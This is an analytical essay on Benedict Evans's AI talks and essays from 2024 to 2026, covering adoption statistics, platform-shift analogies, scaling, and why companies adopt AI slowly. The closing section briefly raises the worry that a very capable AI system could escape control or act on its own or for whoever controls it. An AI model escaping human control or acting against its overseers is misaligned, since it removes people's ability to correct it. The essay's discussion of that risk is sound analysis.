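The argument resumed in May 2026 in the Hacker News discussion of Evans's newest edition. A commenter called keeda wrote that conversation is so flexible that chatbots have "infinite use-cases". Evans, posting as benedictevans, replied that they "absolutely do not", since most people used them a day or two a week or less. keeda then attributed the low use to a shortage of computing power, arguing that labs hold back from promoting AI because they can't serve more demand, and that free users get weaker models, are unimpressed and don't experiment enough to find what would help them.

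Evans had already conceded something close to the second point. In February 2026, in another passage Willison quotes, he described OpenAI's move into advertising as partly a way to give its best models to the 90% or more of users who don't pay, hoping they would use them more. Scarcity is less convincing as a general explanation. When the New York Fed asked firms that didn't use AI why not in August 2026, cost was the reason they cited least, according to its blog Liberty Street Economics. A shortage of chips also doesn't explain why a person with a free app on their phone can't think of anything to ask it on an ordinary day.

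### Use in 2026

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all, but growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gained roughly 50 million weekly users a month in the first part of 2025 and had nearly 800 million by August. Growth from then to 1.2 billion averaged about 30 million a month.

Much of the new use is outside the US. India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the US by late 2025. The share of American voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only slightly between June and November that year, from 36.5% to 38.9%. In February 2026, 44% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they ever used ChatGPT.

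The longest run of figures on daily use covers American employees. The table combines Gallup's results as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, by Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and on Gallup's tracking page.

| Gallup, US employees | Any use at work | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% |
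| Third quarter 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | | 32% | 16% |

Daily users have gone from about a third of frequent users to half, so for work, at least, Evans's puzzle looks more like a time problem than it did in 2025. But data from the original academic survey show little change in how much each user relies on AI. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. (The 2024 figure is higher than the one in the original paper, so only the trend is safe to use.) The share of all work hours that AI assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Together, these figures suggest that AI helped with about 15% of a user's work hours at the start and 16% at the end, so most of the growth in AI-assisted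 hours came from new users.

A smaller share of companies than of workers had adopted AI. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared two surveys from late 2025, in which about 18% of American firms had adopted AI and about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Part of the gap exists because most firms are tiny and large ones adopt more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same Census Bureau survey, weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%. Some of the rest comes from workers using AI that their employer hasn't provided. Among people in Epoch AI's poll who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only 18% said their job provided a chatbot.

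These figures also allow a rough check on the chief information officers' forecasts. In mid-2024, 30% of the officers expected to deploy nothing before 2026, and Evans suspected that even this was optimistic. Around the turn of 2026, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the industries with the highest adoption, were using AI in at least one function. The samples differ, but that is below the 70% of officers who had expected to deploy something by then, so his suspicion looks sound. Among firms of all sizes that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. In the region the St. Louis Fed covers, 34% of firms said in May 2026 that a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25% were still testing it.

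## Is generative AI like the PC, the web and the smartphone?

Evans's default answer is yes. One slide shows the history of computing as a row of boxes for mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. In the Intercom talk he dates the mainframe era from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, and the PC era from then to the mid-1990s. Each shift changed the work done with computers as well as the machines. Mainframes kept records and processed data, while PCs and databases let managers query those records.

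Evans acknowledges that the sequence of PC, web and smartphone is a simplification. In an early 2024 interview with the marketing magazine Contagious, he said that open source, cloud computing and machine learning had overlapped with these shifts, and that the old leaders tended to survive. He noted that Microsoft and IBM were still around and that mobile had been great for Facebook. The May 2026 slides are blunter, with a caption that smartphones made Microsoft "irrelevant". That is an overstatement, since Microsoft is one of the four companies paying for the current shift.

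Four earlier cases are also a small sample to generalize from, and all four succeeded. Evans partly addresses this in a 2026 slide of things that once looked like the future, including portals and Pointcast on the web and WAP and i-mode on phones. He lists today's candidates beside them, including voice, wearables and AI browsers, each with a question mark.

### The precedent that isn't in the row

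The closest comparison in the deck is with image recognition in 2013. Bankers wondered what pictures of dogs had to do with them, and Evans eventually answered that the technology was pattern recognition. That answer leads to the more useful question of which other problems people can turn into pattern recognition. He says the industry spent most of the next decade founding companies to do that. He first used the phrase "infinite interns" for this earlier wave and reused it for LLMs.

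Machine learning became a component of phone cameras, fraud checks and photo search rather than a separate product, and mostly appeared in products from existing companies, while smartphones produced new gatekeepers and new giants. LLMs could become a component, as machine learning did, or reorder the industry, as smartphones did. Evans uses both comparisons and doesn't say which is closer.

By May 2026 Evans had found the description of LLMs that he lacked in 2024. He wrote that older software could automate anything people can describe in logical steps, and that AI adds anything with enough training data and anything "where verification is scalable", meaning that the results are easy enough to check in bulk. This description is more useful than the comparison to interns, because a manager can check whether a task fits it.

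### Cab websites, clouds and elevators

Evans describes three stages in deploying a new technology: companies absorb it as a feature, then innovate with new products, and sometimes redefine the market. His taxi example shows these stages most clearly. The London cab firm Addison Lee put its bookings on a website, and later Uber used the phone's location to change how taxis work. His example from a Jack Lemmon film is similar. In the film's insurance office, each clerk did one calculation and passed it on, like a cell in a spreadsheet. Around 1965, the company would have rented an IBM mainframe to do the same sums, and only over time changed how it ran its business.

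The last stage is the weakest as a forecast. The 2024 slide marks it "Sometimes" and "Tough to predict". In 2026 Evans also added a question mark to the second stage, and compared Uber's effect on New York taxis with Airbnb's on American hotels: "Sometimes software eats the world, and sometimes it only nibbles". A hotel owner in 2010 could not have used the scheme to predict which of these effects software would have on hotels.

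The stages also take a long time. Evans charts a Goldman Sachs survey in which only 30% of companies' computing workloads ran in the public cloud in June 2024, although people in tech regarded cloud as "old and boring". *The AI summer* dates the first attempts to sell companies software in a browser to about 25 years earlier. It also says the survey's record of chief information officers' expectations hints that they are more often too hopeful than too cautious.

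But the 30% is a share of all workloads, including old payroll systems that nobody has a good reason to move. A startup founded in 2015 had no such systems and could run everything in the cloud from its first day. The 30% is therefore poor evidence of how fast a technology can become important, although it is good evidence of how fast large companies move their existing systems.

The automatic elevator shows how this process ends, with people no longer thinking about the automation. Otis launched one in 1950, replacing the attendant with a button. Evans sees the same pattern in software, which people call "AI", then "smart", then "auto", and finally just software. In the 1970s, for example, people called databases AI. Evans quotes computer scientist Larry Tesler's 1970 line that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet".

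This is a convincing account of how people use the word "AI", but it is little help in judging the size of the effect, since the elevator attendants lost their jobs whether or not passengers noticed. Evans seems to have seen this gap. In 2026 he followed the elevator chart with one of accountants, who went through adding machines, mainframes and spreadsheets, and headed it "More often, the job changes".

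### Why a deck about AI ends with clothes and cars

Tesler's line also explains the odd last part of the 2024 deck. Evans rewrites it as "'Tech' is whatever machines haven't done yet?" and surrounds it with slides about industries that machines have already changed. The clearest example is online shopping, which took more than 20 years to reach 20% of American retail. By then, the interesting questions were about shops rather than technology.

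Television is an example. Disney and Netflix have long had bigger budgets than European broadcasters, but this mattered little while the broadcasters could buy American programmes. Streaming let the American companies sell directly to European viewers, so they now compete with the broadcasters. The outcome depends on how viewers like to buy television and whether streaming is less profitable than what it replaced, and a software analyst has no special insight into either. Evans asks whether the electric car market will "work like Android", with many manufacturers using shared software.

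Leaving such questions to each industry makes sense once the technology has stopped changing quickly. Streaming video did roughly the same thing in 2024 as in 2019. But LLMs were changing so fast that a call centre manager who decided in 2024 what they meant for call centres would have had to decide again in 2025 and 2026.

### If it keeps scaling

Evans thinks the comparison with the PC, the web and the smartphone might fail, depending on whether scaling continues. Programmers will use ordinary software to control LLMs if scaling slows, but LLMs might control that software if it doesn't. He separates three levels of product: a feature that rewrites an email, a tool that reads 500 annual reports, and a general system that a user can tell to buy a house. The general system would have to find a solicitor, deal with the bank and work out what else the purchase involves. In autumn 2024 he described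 such a system as "right on the edge of engineering and science fiction".

No earlier platform shift had such a wide range of possible outcomes. Evans told the Intercom audience that nobody who saw the first iPhone wondered what would happen if it could unroll to fill a wall or fly down the street after them. His May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI* makes the same point by comparing LLMs with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets, and they knew how far away the moon was. The people building LLMs have no equivalent of any of these.

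The quotations Evans uses for the two sides, from Kevin Scott and Sergey Brin, are less opposed than they look. All-In Summit's *In conversation with Sergey Brin* (2024), the full interview, shows that when Brin refused to extrapolate "three orders of magnitude ahead", he was talking about articles that project computing sites growing from 100 megawatts to 100 gigawatts. He doubted those projections partly because better algorithms might be contributing more than extra computing power. On a slide about scaling, his remark reads as doubt that the models will keep getting better. In the same interview, he said Google was turning cloud customers away for lack of chips and building as fast as it could.

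Evans was asking two questions at once, whether models would keep improving and whether more computing power would be the cause. His slide on practical limits covers the second, listing lead times for chips and power and the supply of training data. The power problem was real. In his November 2025 slides, Evans puts growth in US electricity demand at about 2% a year and says AI might add another 1%, which is hard to build capacity for quickly.

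Models have clearly kept improving over the last two years. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short on nearly three projects in five, and the index only covers jobs that a client can describe in a brief and hand to a stranger, which leaves out much of what an employee does.

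Mathematics has moved further. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that more proofs followed, including some from Google. Evans's 2024 slide had "Reasoning? (Not yet)". His 2026 description fits much better, because proofs that a computer can check are easy to verify in bulk.

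These results also fit poorly with another of his historical arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, Evans writes that asking an LLM for precise facts may be like asking if an Apple II could match a mainframe's uptime. He argues that new platforms do the old job badly, succeed by doing something else, and "maybe, 20 years later" can do the old job too. But freelance projects and proofs are old jobs, and the models got much better at them in about a year.

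None of this shows that a thousand times more computing power would achieve what Scott's side hoped. The big four's capital spending has risen a little more than threefold since 2024, which even with better chips provides far less than a thousandfold increase in computing power. Scott was right to allow for the trend continuing, but Brin's actual doubt has not been resolved.

### Can "one of two answers" be wrong?

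One of Evans's slides gives two answers to every question about AI, "It will work like every other platform shift" and "No-one knows". This can be tested only when he commits to one of them for a particular question, as he did in the Intercom talk.

A woman from Lloyds Banking Group asked how a regulated bank should combine several AI suppliers. Evans said it would work like any other enterprise software, with big vendors offering a feature, startups offering to plug in, and AI companies coming in from the top. That prediction has held up well. Someone else asked how customer service staff should prepare for AI. He replied that hardly anyone has the job they would have had 20 years ago, and that he didn't think AI was "a different answer". That reply could prove badly wrong if AI takes over most office tasks faster than people can move to new ones.

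The claim that "no-one knows" would also be wrong if somebody turned out to have known, but so far it looks safe. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. People who study the question full time had to move their dates by more than a year at once. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at a single lab, so they may have to move their dates again.

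The bigger fault is that the slide has no place for a third kind of answer, that somebody does know and it's different this time. For example, consumers had to buy a new device to use PCs and smartphones, but in 2024 everyone could see that they wouldn't need one for generative AI. Evans says so himself when he explains how ChatGPT spread so fast. His remark about the iPhone is another known difference.

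By May 2026, Evans had reworded the first answer as "What happened the last time that everything changed?" He now suggests looking at history but no longer promises that it will repeat. This version is even harder to refute, but it's better advice. He replaced the old title with "AI Questions" for the edition he gave at Slush in November 2026.

### Why companies change slowly

Evans made his best defence of the comparison in September 2026, in *AI, tools and transformation*, where he accepts most of the progress in the models. He argues that most people don't think about building tools. A very good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients, and doesn't notice that a task could be done another way. Everyone in Silicon Valley builds tools, and he thinks this is why people there like the idea that AI will sweep away the hundreds of programs a big company runs. On that view, the programs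 will go because anyone can now ask a model for a tool or have it do the task.

Even when someone notices a problem, the right fix may be unclear, and many successful software companies came after half a dozen others had tried and failed. Everyone else then has to adopt the fix. A better way to handle invoices may affect 500 people in five departments and involve three record systems and four sets of regulators. One clever employee can't make that change alone, so it becomes a purchase and "an 18-month sales process".

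Evans also explains why the number of programs keeps growing. People improvise with spreadsheets and email until a task becomes frequent, shared and risky, and then the company wants audits, security and someone to hold responsible. A firm that hires ten graduates a year can manage with a shared folder, but PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, can't. AI changes the point at which a firm outgrows improvised tools, and the chatbot becomes another of those tools. In his view, giving every employee a chatbot is like giving everyone a PC and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983, or a web browser in 1997, which was worth doing but wasn't how any retailer built its online business.

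This fits what people report. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says most professionals get "only a modest uplift" while a few experience "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". Fowler, a software developer, regularly uses free chatbots to see what most people see, and finds that their unreliability makes them much less useful.

AI agents are improving faster than large companies buy software. In October 2025, the best agent could complete one freelance project in 40. By December 2026, the best could complete two in five, and a company that had started an 18-month purchase in October 2025 would still not have signed. Its pilots would have tested a product that no longer resembles what's on sale. A good enough model could also do some of the work that Evans sees as part of the bottleneck. He describes engineers who walk around a law firm and spot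 what the lawyers can't see.

His argument is also weakest when applied to the AI labs. Their staff are the tool-builders he describes, and because the labs own the models, they can use them without a sales process. If AI speeds up AI research, that will happen well before most companies have reorganized work such as invoicing, and slow adoption at those companies won't delay it.

### What slow deployment doesn't answer

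The 2024 slides don't discuss catastrophic risk. In an aside in *The AI summer*, Evans says he thinks "doomers" (people who argue that AGI could threaten humanity) are naive, partly because getting people and companies to use AI is slow and messy.

*Ways to think about AGI* takes them more seriously. Evans accepts that many are sincere, but objects that they define AGI as something that will outgrow people and escape control, and so assume what they need to prove. He adds that experts disagree, and that averaging their guesses doesn't produce knowledge. He admits that his Apollo analogy is flawed, because a failed moon landing couldn't have ended humanity. He also doubts that a ban could work for long, because the technology is public and the chips will spread. He concludes that, by default, AI will become more software and more automation, with some pain along the way, and calls this "the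 answer I prefer myself".

A preference is a weak argument, as Evans seems to know, and the point about deployment adds little to it. How quickly companies buy AI affects jobs, profits and how much time regulators have. But the worry about very capable systems is what one of them could do, on its own or for whoever controls it, and it could do this while most large companies are still running pilots.
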